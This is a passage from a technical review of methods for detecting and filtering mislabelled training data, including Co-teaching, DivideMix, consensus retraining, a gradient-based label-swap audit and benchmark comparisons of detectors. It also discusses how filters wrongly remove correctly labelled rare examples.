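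Even the correct drop rate matches the share of wrong labels in a batch only on average. In batches of 128 with 45% noise, the number of wrong labels has a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of about 6. A batch with 69 wrong labels has only 59 correct ones, so a network that keeps 70 images must train on at least 11 mislabeled images. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, make this objection to all methods that drop a fixed share of each batch.

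Some researchers still use Co-teaching. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies it to telescope images to tell real changes in the sky from artefacts. The astronomers could set the share of examples to drop because they had controlled the noise themselves. They warn that the standard rule may discard informative examples of real events when the label errors are in the other class.

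### What replaced Co-teaching

Later methods changed how many examples the networks reject and what happens to those examples. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes how DivideMix, one of the best-known successors, differs from the early methods. DivideMix also trains two networks that filter for each other, but it filters the whole training set once per epoch instead of batch by batch. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for the low losses and one for the high, and rejects the examples that probably belong to the high curve, so the user no longer has to supply a noise rate. The rejected examples stay in training without their labels, much like the compromise for electrocardiograms that Frénay and Verleysen describe. *GAMR* (2026) describes this reuse as the main advance over the early methods and attributes large gains in accuracy to it.

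Judging the whole data set in every epoch is slow when there are millions of examples. Sun and colleagues therefore return to selecting within each batch, but with a threshold for each class that adapts during training. They accept a label if the network's prediction is close to it, or if the labels of the most similar images agree with the predictions for those images. They also separate out images that belong to none of the classes, which are common in web data.

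*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* points out that Co-teaching and DivideMix both still need wrong labels to be harder to fit than correct ones, so that the losses form two separate groups.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* compared such methods with plain training on PathMNIST, a set of about 107,000 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Stopped" means the network comes from the epoch with the best accuracy on validation data whose labels were as noisy as the training labels.

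| Noise | Plain, last epochs | Plain, stopped | Co-teaching, stopped | DivideMix, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 84.0 | 91.3 | 89.6 | 93.9 |
| Random, 50% | 52.3 | 93.0 | 87.7 | 90.2 |
| Example-dependent, 20% | 86.0 | 93.4 | 90.3 | 92.9 |
| Example-dependent, 50% | 56.5 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 88.4 |

Plain training that stopped at the right time beat Co-teaching in three of the four cases and DivideMix in two, even with the stopping point chosen on noisy validation data. Selection helped a great deal only with 50% example-dependent noise, where it added 12 to 13 points. That is surprising, since example-dependent errors are supposed to be the hardest to detect by loss. However, the benchmark generated these errors with a model, and they may be easier to separate from correct labels than doctors' mistakes are. The results are averages over three runs, and some varied by several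 points between runs.

### Retraining on the labels a network agrees with

A network that judges its own training data can repeat its own mistakes, but Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that it can also correct mistakes in the labels. They train a network on the noisy labels, use it to predict the class of every training example, and train again from scratch in one of two ways. *Full retraining* replaces every label with the prediction. *Consensus-based retraining* keeps only the examples whose label matches the prediction, so the network filters its own training data without cross-validation.

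They argue that a classifier averages over many labels. Suppose there are 300 examples in two classes and 40% of the labels are wrong. The 120 wrong labels cancel 120 of the 180 correct ones, so the classifier learns about as much as it would from 60 correct labels. That may be enough to make it 89% accurate, although only 60% of the labels are correct. If its predictions on the training examples are also 89% correct, the second round of training has 234 more correct labels than wrong ones, instead of 60. In a simulation with these numbers and 50 features, full retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.7%. When the two classes were closer together, the first classifier was 68% accurate and retraining did not improve it.

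Das and colleagues proved that retraining increases accuracy under these conditions:

- There are two classes, which a flat boundary separates perfectly, with a gap between them.
- Every label has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others.
- p is close to one half.
- The classifier is a simple linear one that adds up the features of the training examples, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.
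- With d features, the number of examples is at least about d/(1 − 2p)², up to a logarithmic factor, and at most about d²/(1 − 2p)².

With 100 features and 40% noise, the last condition gives a range of roughly 2,500 to 250,000 examples, ignoring constants. Below this range, the first classifier's predictions are no more accurate than the labels it learned from. Das and colleagues suspect that the upper limit comes from their method of proof.

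The theorem covers full retraining, in which the classifier relabels every training example. Das and colleagues leave a proof for the self-filter to future work, so the evidence for it is experimental. They trained ResNet-18 networks on images whose labels a privacy procedure had randomly altered to hide each person's true label. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 and the last three for CIFAR-100, and all figures are percentages.

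| Correct labels | First network | Full retraining | Agreed labels only | Share of examples kept | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.6 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 31 | 76.2 |
| 57.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 55 | 92.7 |
| 76.7 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 76 | 95.9 |
| 22.4 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 11 | 76.1 |
| 46.3 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 51.3 | 34 | 91.6 |
| 68.1 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 56 | 94.8 |

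The self-filter did best in every row, even the last, where the network's predictions on the training data (66.5% correct) were slightly worse than the recorded labels. Two unreliable sources seldom make the same mistake when there are 100 classes, so their agreement is strong evidence that the label is correct. The last row implies that the filter removed about 91% of the wrong labels and 22% of the correct ones.

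These conditions favour a self-filter because at least 23% of the labels were wrong and the errors were random, so the network had no pattern of errors to learn. CIFAR-100N has the same images as CIFAR-100, but its labels come from human annotators and about 40% of them are wrong. Accuracy on it rose by only 2.2 points (55.5% to 57.7%), compared with 3.7 to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 with random errors.

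When training stopped also mattered more than the filter, because a network that has memorised its labels agrees with the wrong ones too. Das and colleagues normally used 5,000 clean validation labels to decide when to stop. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, they trained a larger network without those labels, for 100 epochs instead of 40. The filter then raised accuracy from 26.0% to 30.5%, but the network trained for 40 epochs had reached 37.5% without any filter.

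Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, worked out the best way to combine given and predicted labels in a similar two-class model. Repeated retraining improved a poor first model but could make a good one worse. Classical self-filters likewise did harm or had no effect on data sets with few known errors. The researchers also tested their method on a pretrained network that learned to tell photographs of pho from photographs of ramen, with 45% of the labels flipped. After ten rounds, the self-filter raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9%, and the calculated mixture of both labels raised it to 76.6%. With nearly half of the labels wrong, the self-filter wasted information by discarding every example whose given and predicted labels disagreed.

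### The label-swap audit

Someone who receives a finished network and its training data cannot go back to an early epoch. By the end of training, the network's predictions match the wrong labels and its loss on them is small. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026; not the *CleanML* group) uses the network's gradients to look for the wrong labels.

The *gradient* of an example lists how much, and in which direction, a small change to each parameter would change the loss on that example. The audit uses the parameters of a few layers near the end of the network:

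1. Compute the gradient of each example under its recorded label. Ignore the signs and divide by the total, so that the entries add up to 1. The result, the *gradient allocation*, records where in the network the example calls for change, regardless of how much.
2. Average the allocations of all the examples that carry the same label.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation.
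4. Compute the allocation again as if the example belonged to that class.
5. For each of the two labels, take the similarity to that label's own class average and subtract the highest similarity to any other class average. Flag the example if the difference is larger for the new label than for the recorded one.

The division in step 1 preserves the signal through memorisation. If the network gives the recorded label the probability p, every entry in the gradient contains the factor 1 − p. Suppose the gradient for a mislabelled cat is (0.54, −0.27, 0.09) when p is 0.1. Its allocation is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). When p reaches 0.999, the gradient shrinks to (0.0006, −0.0003, 0.0001), but the allocation is still (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). In practice, the rest of the gradient also changes as the network learns, so the allocation does not stay exactly the same.

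An allocation depends on both the image and the label. A cat labelled "dog" activates the network as cats do but produces the errors of the label "dog", so it resembles neither class closely. Its similarity might be 0.70 to the dogs and 0.72 to the cats, a difference of −0.02 for "dog". If it were labelled "cat", its similarity might be 0.90 to the cats and 0.65 to the dogs, a difference of 0.25. The audit flags the image and proposes "cat" as its label.

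Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10N, which has the images of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. They trained two networks pretrained on ImageNet, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, for 40 epochs, by which time the networks reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels. The allocations distinguished wrong labels from correct ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss, the size of the gradient and a related measure of an example's influence on itself.

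| Network | Score | After 2 epochs | After 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | loss | 0.980 | 0.757 |
| ViT-S | label swap | 0.992 | 0.965 |
| ConvNeXt-T | loss | 0.981 | 0.741 |
| ConvNeXt-T | label swap | 0.989 | 0.954 |

Plain loss after two epochs did better than the label swap after 40. The audit is therefore most useful when only the finished network is available. Someone who controls the training can save an early copy and use its loss instead.

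### Retraining without the flagged examples

Li and colleagues then removed the flagged examples and trained again with the same settings. They did this for eleven sets of noisy labels and both networks, 22 settings in all, and repeated each one five times. As a control they removed the same number of examples at random, as Oates and Jensen had recommended in 1997. These are some of the results for ViT-S, in per cent:

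| Labels | Removed | Wrong among removed | Original accuracy | Without flagged examples | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, mildest version | 5.2 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest version | 29.8 | 97.5 | 72.1 | 89.1 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random errors | 56.4 | 99.5 | 48.1 | 94.7 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 20.6 | 95.5 | 68.9 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| Food-101N (labels from the web) | 14.2 | 72.6 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 79.9 |
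| CIFAR-100, clean labels | 1.2 | – | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.9 |

Retraining without the flagged examples gave a more accurate network in every one of the 22 noisy settings. The average gain was 11.5 points, and the largest was 47. Removing examples at random changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gain came from the choice of which examples to remove. On clean labels the audit removed at most 1.2% of the data, and accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points. Few of the filters in the earlier sections discarded so little good data.

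The average gain is probably larger than most users would see. The original networks trained well past their peak test accuracy because the experiment required them to fit the wrong labels. The random control trained for just as long, so it does not show how much of the gain early stopping alone would have produced.

### Errors the audit misses

The audit is worse at finding errors that are easy to make, such as labeling one kind of tree as another. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels name a class closely related to the correct one. With ViT-S, the audit found 28% of these errors and 54% of the others. In a test with 1,000 species of plants and animals, it found 97% of the labels that the researchers had changed to a random species, but only 49% of those changed to a related one. The result also depends on the network being audited. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, the audit found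 72% of the errors with ViT-S and 61% with ConvNeXt-T.

Confident learning finds more human errors but also raises more false flags. Li and colleagues trained four more networks to get the out-of-sample probabilities it uses. In the table, "found" is the share of wrong labels that each method flagged, calculated from the published counts where necessary, and "correct" is the share of flagged labels that were actually wrong.

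| Labels | Share wrong | Confident learning: found | Correct | Audit: found | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, mildest version | 8.3% | 64% | 92% | 51% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest version | 39.4% | 81% | 93% | 72% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10H (one annotator per image) | 5.2% | 66% | 83% | 24% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 70% | 84% | 45% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random errors | 19.7% | 89% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
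| Food-101N | 19.2% | 48% | 46% | 50% | 74% |

Over the eleven noisy settings with ViT-S, the two methods ranked the labels about equally well. The average AUC was 0.969 for confident learning and 0.958 for the audit, a difference that could be chance. Retraining gave almost the same accuracy after either method (90.3% and 90.2%), but only 85.8% after removing the examples with the highest loss in the finished network. The audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while the four extra networks took about 23 minutes. When the researchers moved 40% of the labels in the affected classes to a similar class, the audit was clearly better, with an AUC of 0.935 against 0.691 on CIFAR-100. Confident learning's networks had probably learned the confusion, as Larson and Leach's did with the tobacco documents.

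On text, the audit is much weaker. In nine tests with three language models, its average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the other scores that use only the finished network. In a set of news articles, human annotators had mislabelled 37% of the examples, but with RoBERTa, an older language model, the audit flagged less than 1% of the articles. In a set of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, 39% of the labels were wrong, and the share flagged ranged from 2% to 47% across five runs. Li and colleagues present the share flagged as a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, but it exceeded the true share in two of those five runs.

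## Comparing detectors across networks, data sets and kinds of noise

Confident learning and the label-swap audit each did better on some kinds of label error. Such differences are hard to interpret when each new method is tested in its own way, often against only one or two other methods. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva ran 25 detectors under the same conditions on 17 sets of noisy labels, ten for images and seven for tabular data.

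### Three choices behind a detector

They describe a detector by three choices:

- whether the network that judges an example has trained on it (in-sample) or not (out-of-sample)
- how to score the disagreement between the network's output and the recorded label
- how to combine the scores from different epochs

Small-loss selection, for example, is in-sample, scores disagreement by the loss and uses only the current epoch. Breaking methods down this way also showed which combinations nobody had tried. Pickler and colleagues tested eight of these, including the one they recommended.

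Besides the loss, the most important score is the *logit margin*. A network's last layer gives each class a number, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit margin is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the recorded class, which works out as

logit margin = ln(probability of the most likely other class / probability of the recorded class)

It is positive when the network prefers another class to the recorded one. (The margin in the explanation of Byrd and Lipton's result had the opposite sign.)

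The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded class, so the two scores can rank examples differently. Suppose a fifth of the dogs in a ten-class data set are labelled "cat", and the network has learned this. The table compares such a dog with a blurred photograph of a real cat, for which the network spreads its probability over all ten classes.

| Image labelled "cat" | Probability of "cat" | Most likely other class | Loss | Logit margin |
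|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Blurred cat | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.90 | −0.46 |

The correctly labelled cat is more suspect by loss, but the dog is more suspect by margin. If the dogs' wrong labels were instead spread evenly over nine classes, "cat" would have a probability of about 0.02 for the dog. The dog's loss would then be 3.8, and both scores would rank it first.

A simpler score, *class mismatch*, is 1 when the predicted class differs from the label and 0 otherwise. Its average over training is the share of epochs in which the two differed.

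It also matters whether a detector averages losses or probabilities over epochs. Suppose a network gives a label a probability of 0.001 in one epoch and 0.9 in the next two. The average loss is 2.37, mostly because of the first epoch. The average probability is 0.60, which corresponds to a loss of 0.51. A label whose probability stays at 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 either way, so it looks less suspect than the first label if the detector averages losses, but more suspect if it averages probabilities.

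### The share of wrong labels missed

Pickler and colleagues flag as many examples as there are wrong labels and measure the share of wrong labels that the detector misses. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, they flag the 50 most suspect examples. If 40 of those are mislabelled, the detector has missed 10 of the 50 wrong labels, or 20%. The other 10 flags are false, which is also 20% of the flags. The two shares are always equal because the number of flags equals the number of wrong labels.

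A detector that picked examples at random would miss 95% of the errors here, where 5% of the labels are wrong, but only 60% if 40% were wrong. Miss rates at different noise levels are therefore not directly comparable. The measure also requires the true noise rate, which a user would have to estimate.

### Ten sets of noisy image labels

Pickler and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on the CIFAR images and larger networks on Clothing1M (photographs of clothes) and Food-101N, which already contained label errors. They chose the settings and the length of training by accuracy on validation data with the same kind of noise as the training data, since users rarely have clean labels. Training therefore usually ended before the network had memorised many wrong labels.

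The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that five in-sample detectors missed. "Averaged network" takes the loss from a network whose parameters are averaged over all epochs. "Loss clusters" is CTRL, which groups the loss curves within each class and counts how often an example falls in a high-loss group.

| Labels | Last loss | Mean loss | Margin of mean probabilities | Averaged network | Loss clusters |
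|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 8.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pair | 13.3 | 15.6 | 6.1 | 18.6 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 12.6 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 9.6 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pair | 49.3 | 47.1 | 17.7 | 54.9 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | 33.9 | 26.3 | 23.4 | 32.4 | 44.5 |
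| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 15.8 | 17.2 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 38.1 |
| Clothing1M, 38% wrong | 32.3 | 32.1 | 28.4 | 31.6 | 44.2 |
| Food-101N, 19% wrong | 43.8 | 36.2 | 35.1 | 44.7 | 40.1 |

With random errors, the choice of detector makes a difference of a few points. It matters much more with pair errors, especially with 100 classes, where the last epoch's loss misses almost half of the wrong labels and the margin of mean probabilities misses 18%. Pickler and colleagues explain the margin's advantage with the same reasoning as in the example of the dog and the blurred cat. They think the advantage carries over to CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M because people also confuse an image with only a few similar classes.

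The margin of mean probabilities was within two points of the best of the 25 detectors on all ten sets. It was best on both versions of CIFAR-10N and on Clothing1M. On Food-101N, the loss of the same mean probabilities did better (33.1%). Average class mismatch was slightly better with pair errors on CIFAR-10 (5.6%) but worse with 20% random errors on CIFAR-100 (12.5%).

Most detectors did no better than chance on one Clothing1M class, in which 1,185 labels were wrong and 149 were right. When nearly nine in ten labels in a class are wrong, the network learns the wrong labels as the normal pattern for that class.

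These results cannot isolate the effect of network design, because each design was used with different data. Chaudhry and colleagues' X-ray experiment is better evidence that the network matters. The images and designs stayed the same, but which method worked better still depended on whether the networks were pretrained.

### A reversal on CIFAR-10N

In the table above, averaging the loss over training is better than using the last epoch on the mildly noisy version of CIFAR-10N and worse on the very noisy one. A second experiment by Pickler and colleagues shows how much this depends on the conditions. They set aside 10% of the training images, checked some of those labels, and used them to choose which epochs to average. They then measured the miss rate on the other 90%. These are the results without any checked labels and with 1% of the labels checked, which is at most 500 images:

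| CIFAR-10N labels | Last loss, no checks | Mean loss, no checks | Last loss, 1% checked | Mean loss, 1% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% wrong | 33.9 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 25.1 |
| 40% wrong | 15.8 | 17.1 | 16.0 | 12.9 |

Without checked labels, the order reverses between the two rows, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. But the rows differ in training as well as in the amount of noise. The network for the mildly noisy labels trained for 100 epochs, while the one for the very noisy labels trained for 35, with an initial learning rate ten times as high and a weaker penalty on large parameters. The experiment cannot show which of these differences caused the reversal.

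The reversal also disappears once a few labels have been checked. For the very noisy labels, every tuned averaging window began at epoch 30 or later, after the step size had dropped, which suggests that the early epochs were the problem. A network that is still changing quickly gives large losses to many correctly labeled examples, and a plain average counts those epochs as much as the later ones. The researchers had also doubled the length of training for this experiment, which let the tuned windows run past epoch 35, so the extra epochs may explain part of the gain.

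The reversal occurs only with the loss. The average logit margin beat the last epoch's margin on both versions (23.9% against 33.4%, and 13.1% against 15.0%). Pickler and colleagues conclude that tuning rarely changes the ranking of the methods, which is true of the margin of mean probabilities but not of the pair that reversed.

### Seven tables

For tabular data, they trained small networks on seven data sets with 20% random errors. The columns are the same as for the images.

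| Data | Last loss | Mean loss | Margin of mean probabilities | Averaged network | Loss clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal heart traces | 45.4 | 32.1 | 30.6 | 28.5 | 23.5 |
| Credit card fraud | 13.6 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Human activity | 33.9 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Letters | 9.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Mushrooms | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Satellite images | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 9.6 |
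| Electric motors | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The detectors rank quite differently on tabular data than on images. The averaged network was among the worst detectors on images but was competitive on most of the tabular data sets. Pickler and colleagues attribute this to the small networks training for hundreds of epochs, which gave the early, poorly fitted versions little weight in the average. Loss clusters, in one version or another, were best on four of the seven tabular data sets. They did badly on several of the image sets, even though the researchers gave the method the true noise rate.

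Long training also let some of the networks memorise their labels. On the human activity data, where the network trained for 797 epochs, the last epoch's loss missed 34% of the wrong labels, while the average loss missed only 5.5%. Checking 5% of the labels let the researchers pick a better epoch, whose loss alone missed 4.7%. But checking too few labels can make detection worse. When they checked 1% of the mushroom labels (about 60, of which about 12 would have been wrong), the miss rate of the average loss rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

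*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* recommends the margin of mean probabilities when nothing is known about the noise. This method needs one ordinary training run, with the network's outputs saved at every epoch. On the human activity data it missed twice as many errors as the best method, and on the fetal heart traces it missed 31% of errors against the best method's 21%, so the paper's claim that it stays close to the best in all 17 settings is too strong.

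### Out-of-sample scores

A network can memorise the label of an example it trains on, which is why misclassification filters and confident learning use cross-validation. Pickler and colleagues tested several detectors with and without it. With cross-validation, the last epoch's margin missed fewer label errors in only four of the 17 settings, and the average margin in only one. On CIFAR-10 with pair errors, cross-validation raised the average margin's miss rate from 8% to 19%.

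They suggest this is because each cross-validation network trains on less data, and because the networks may differ in confidence, which would distort a ranking that mixes their scores. Cross-validation did help the last epoch's margin on the three tables where the networks had memorised many labels. An average over training already includes the epochs before memorisation, so it needs this protection less.

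Confident learning's default rule is an exception, since it did better out of sample in 15 of the 17 settings. This is probably because its thresholds rise when the network has partly memorised the recorded labels, so fewer examples reach the threshold for another class. But even with cross-validation, every version of confident learning missed more errors than the in-sample margin of mean probabilities in all 17 settings.

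That comparison could have been unfair to confident learning, which chooses its own number of flags. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated it on the images with the number confident learning had chosen, and the margin still missed fewer errors every time. With the default rule's number of flags on Food-101N, the miss rates were 40% for the margin and 68% for confident learning.

These results apply to networks whose training is stopped at a sensible point. They provide little evidence about networks like those in the label-swap experiments, which had reproduced nearly all of their wrong labels.

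### Perfect relabelling

The benchmark assumes that an expert checks every flagged example and gives it the correct label, so a false flag takes some of the expert's time but does not harm the data. If the user removes the flagged examples instead, every false flag discards a correctly labelled example. On Food-101N, the margin of mean probabilities misses 35% of the errors, so 35% of its flags are false, and removing all the flagged images would discard about 8% of the correctly labelled ones. The benchmark would also rate two detectors with the same miss rate as equal, although they could discard very different examples.

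Pickler and colleagues argue that mistakes in relabelling would affect all detectors proportionally, so their ranking would stay the same. This holds only if the experts' mistakes don't depend on which detector chose the examples. But detectors differ in how many ambiguous images they flag, which people also find hard to label. When workers reviewed the labels that confident learning had flagged as errors in ImageNet, only about half had a clear correction.

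### Measuring the final learner instead

George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, tested what happens after a detector flags examples. They also break detectors down into parts, but they treat the *base model*, the learner that judges the labels, as a separate choice. They tested ten detection methods on 19 text and tabular data sets, probably the same ones that the calibration study used later, and trained about three million models.

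Most of the methods ran with two base models, a linear model and gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The same two models served as final learners. The label errors came from either imperfect labelling rules or random changes. George and colleagues removed the most suspect examples, trained the final learner on the rest and rescaled its test loss so that 200 is the loss after training on all the data and 100 is the loss after training only on the correctly labelled examples. For example, a filter scores 187 if it lowers the Amazon loss from 0.63 to 0.59 when a perfect filter would lower it to 0.33.

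This measure does count the harm from removing good examples, and its results often differ from those based on ranking labels. Detectors that ranked wrong labels well tended to produce better final learners, but the correlation was only mild. One reason may be that most detectors removed a larger share of the smaller classes, which made the classes less balanced, but filtering each class separately did not consistently help.

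The most important result for users is that filtering usually improved the final learner when George and colleagues used correctly labelled validation data to decide how many examples to remove. When the validation labels contained the same errors as the training labels, filtering didn't help, and removing nothing usually appeared to be best. A model that has learned the faulty rules behind those errors scores well on such validation data, so a filter that corrects the errors seems to do harm. George and colleagues ask why anyone with clean labels should use them to choose a threshold instead of training on them.

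Detectors that did well on random errors did not necessarily do well on rule-based ones, which casts doubt on the usual practice of testing detectors on random errors. Filtering also worked less well on the rule-based errors, which may be partly because the rules often produced more errors. The random noise replaced 30% of the labels with a class drawn from all the classes. In a two-class data set, half of the replacements would leave the label unchanged, so only 15% of the labels would be wrong. The rules mislabelled more than 15% in ten of the 15 two-class data sets.

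### The choice of base model

In George and colleagues' experiment, the linear base model gave the better result for most combinations of method and data set, whether the final learner was linear or tree-based. This did not support their expectation that a filter would work best when the base model and the final learner were of different kinds and so resisted different errors. Smith and Martinez's results with self-filters do suggest that using different kinds works better.

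The base model therefore had a more consistent effect than the detection method. No method was clearly best. AGRA, which flags an example when learning from it would push the model in a different direction from the other examples, was the most reliable, but its results overlapped heavily with those of the other methods. The methods borrowed from deep learning gave mixed results. One of them measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the features, and how much that response varies during training. It was among the best with the linear model, while some of the others brought no significant gain. George and colleagues report the direction of the base model's effect, but not how many places each method would move in the ranking if the base model changed.

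In the Google Play study, by contrast, a linear detector did more harm than the others to a final model made of trees. The difference may lie in the data. Ten of the benchmark's 19 data sets represent texts by the words they contain, which suits linear models. The benchmark researchers could also use clean labels to limit how much the filter removed, whereas the Google Play researchers had none and dropped every flagged app.

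### Later comparisons on tables

*Benchmarking machine learning methods for the identification of mislabeled data* (Nazaretyan, Leser and Kircher, 2025) tested 20 methods on tabular data with artificial label errors and on a genomic data set with known errors. Most methods worked best when 20% to 30% of the labels were wrong. At that level, the best filters found about 80% of the errors, and 58% to 65% of their flags were correct. This is close to what we would expect from a detector that is right on 80% of both the mislabeled and the correctly labeled examples, which would have 50% correct flags at 20% noise and 63% at 30%.

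Averaged over all the tests, the methods found between 48% and 77% of the wrong labels, but only 16% to 55% of their flags were correct. No single method was best in every test, though groups of detectors often beat individual ones.

Ali and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors can change with the noise level on the same data set. They compared their weighted combination of eight detectors with confident learning alone, at six noise levels from 5% to 50%. Like Pickler and colleagues, they flagged as many examples as they had corrupted, so their F1 score is one minus the miss rate. On chess positions, confident learning was better at every noise level. On a set of genetic variants, the combination was better, and its F1 score was more than 0.05 higher at 40% and 50% noise. On the Adult census data, the combination's F1 score was clearly higher at 20% noise but lower at some other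 levels.

The noise level in this experiment also changes the kind of error. Ali and colleagues corrupted the labels about which a linear classifier was least confident, so at 5% noise only the most doubtful examples have wrong labels, and at 50% many ordinary ones do too. Two of their eight detectors did not use the labels and flagged only examples with unusual features. These detectors were of little use on most of the data, since an example with typical features can also have a wrong label.

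## Correctly labelled rare examples that filters remove

An *exception* is a correctly labelled example that looks mislabelled because few other examples resemble it and the most similar ones belong to another class. Misclassification filters remove exceptions along with mislabelled examples, and a better detector does not fully solve this problem.

### One patient with a rash

A hypothetical disease nearly always raises the level of a certain protein in the blood, but a rare form leaves the protein at its normal level and causes a rash on the palms. In a hospital's records of 1,000 patients, one woman labelled "ill" has normal protein and a rash on her palms. Nobody else has such a rash, and everyone else with normal protein is healthy. She may have the rare form, or she may be a healthy person whose work irritates her hands and whom a clerk mislabelled.

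A misclassification filter removes her record in both cases, for the following reasons:

1. The filter compares her label with the prediction of a detector that did not train on her record.
2. That prediction depends only on her features and on the other 999 records.
3. Her features and the other records are the same whether she is ill or healthy, so the prediction is the same too. Here it is "healthy".
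4. Her label is "ill" in both cases, so the filter flags her in both.

The argument doesn't depend on the detector's design or accuracy, so it applies equally to a vote of many detectors or a score based on probabilities. Telling a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled rare one takes information from outside the data, such as the patient's medical notes, a second test, or an idea of how often clerks make mistakes compared with how often rare forms occur.

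Wrongly removing the woman's record matters when another patient arrives with the same rash. A learner flexible enough to fit the record will classify that patient as ill if the record is kept and as healthy if it is removed. If keeping a wrong label is as harmful as removing a correct one, the record is worth keeping whenever its label is more likely to be right than wrong. With several such patients in the data, the detector may learn the pattern from the others and flag none of them. A nearest-neighbour detector may need only one other case, while a decision tree that requires five examples for each branch needs more. Like other false flags, exceptions make up a larger share of what a filter removes when few labels are wrong.

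### What a network loses without its memorised examples

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much neural networks depend on exceptions, to test a theory that Feldman had proposed a year earlier. The theory holds that natural data have a "long tail" of rare types, many with a single representative in the training set. Since a learner cannot tell those representatives from outliers and errors, it has to memorise all three to come close to the best possible accuracy.

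They define the memorisation of a training example as the difference between two probabilities:

memorisation = P(network predicts the recorded label, trained with the example) − P(network predicts the recorded label, trained without it)

If networks reproduce a label 98% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, its memorisation is 0.88. Measuring memorisation directly would take millions of training runs, because each example needs its own set of networks. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and missing from that of about 600, so they could use the same networks to estimate memorisation for every image. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and the MNIST digits.

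A large network reproduces almost every label it trains on, so an example's memorisation is roughly the share of networks that predict a different label when they have not trained on it. Removing highly memorised examples is therefore much like filtering by a vote of several hundred networks of the same design.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the images had a memorisation of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The loss was larger even though the highly memorised images included mislabelled ones, whose removal should have helped. Feldman and Zhang suggest this is probably because most randomly chosen images are easy, and a model learns little from them that it doesn't learn from the others.

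Northcutt and colleagues had found that removing suspect ImageNet images raised accuracy. The results are compatible because confident learning removes an image only when the network clearly favours another class, whereas a cut-off of 0.3 also removes many images that networks that were not trained on them label correctly more than half the time.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a training image and a test image in which training on the first raised a network's chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They counted only training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images. Of those test images, 1,298 appeared in only one pair. MNIST, whose digits vary little and which has many examples per class, had 35 pairs.

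On CIFAR-100 there were 1,015 pairs, so their training images make up at most about 2% of the training set. Removing these images from training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

This loss is probably larger than a user would see. Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on these particular test images, and other training images would matter more on a new test set. Some pairs were also near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. In the ImageNet comparison with random removal, the choice of images did not depend on the test set, which avoids the selection problem. Near-duplicates may account for part of that loss too.

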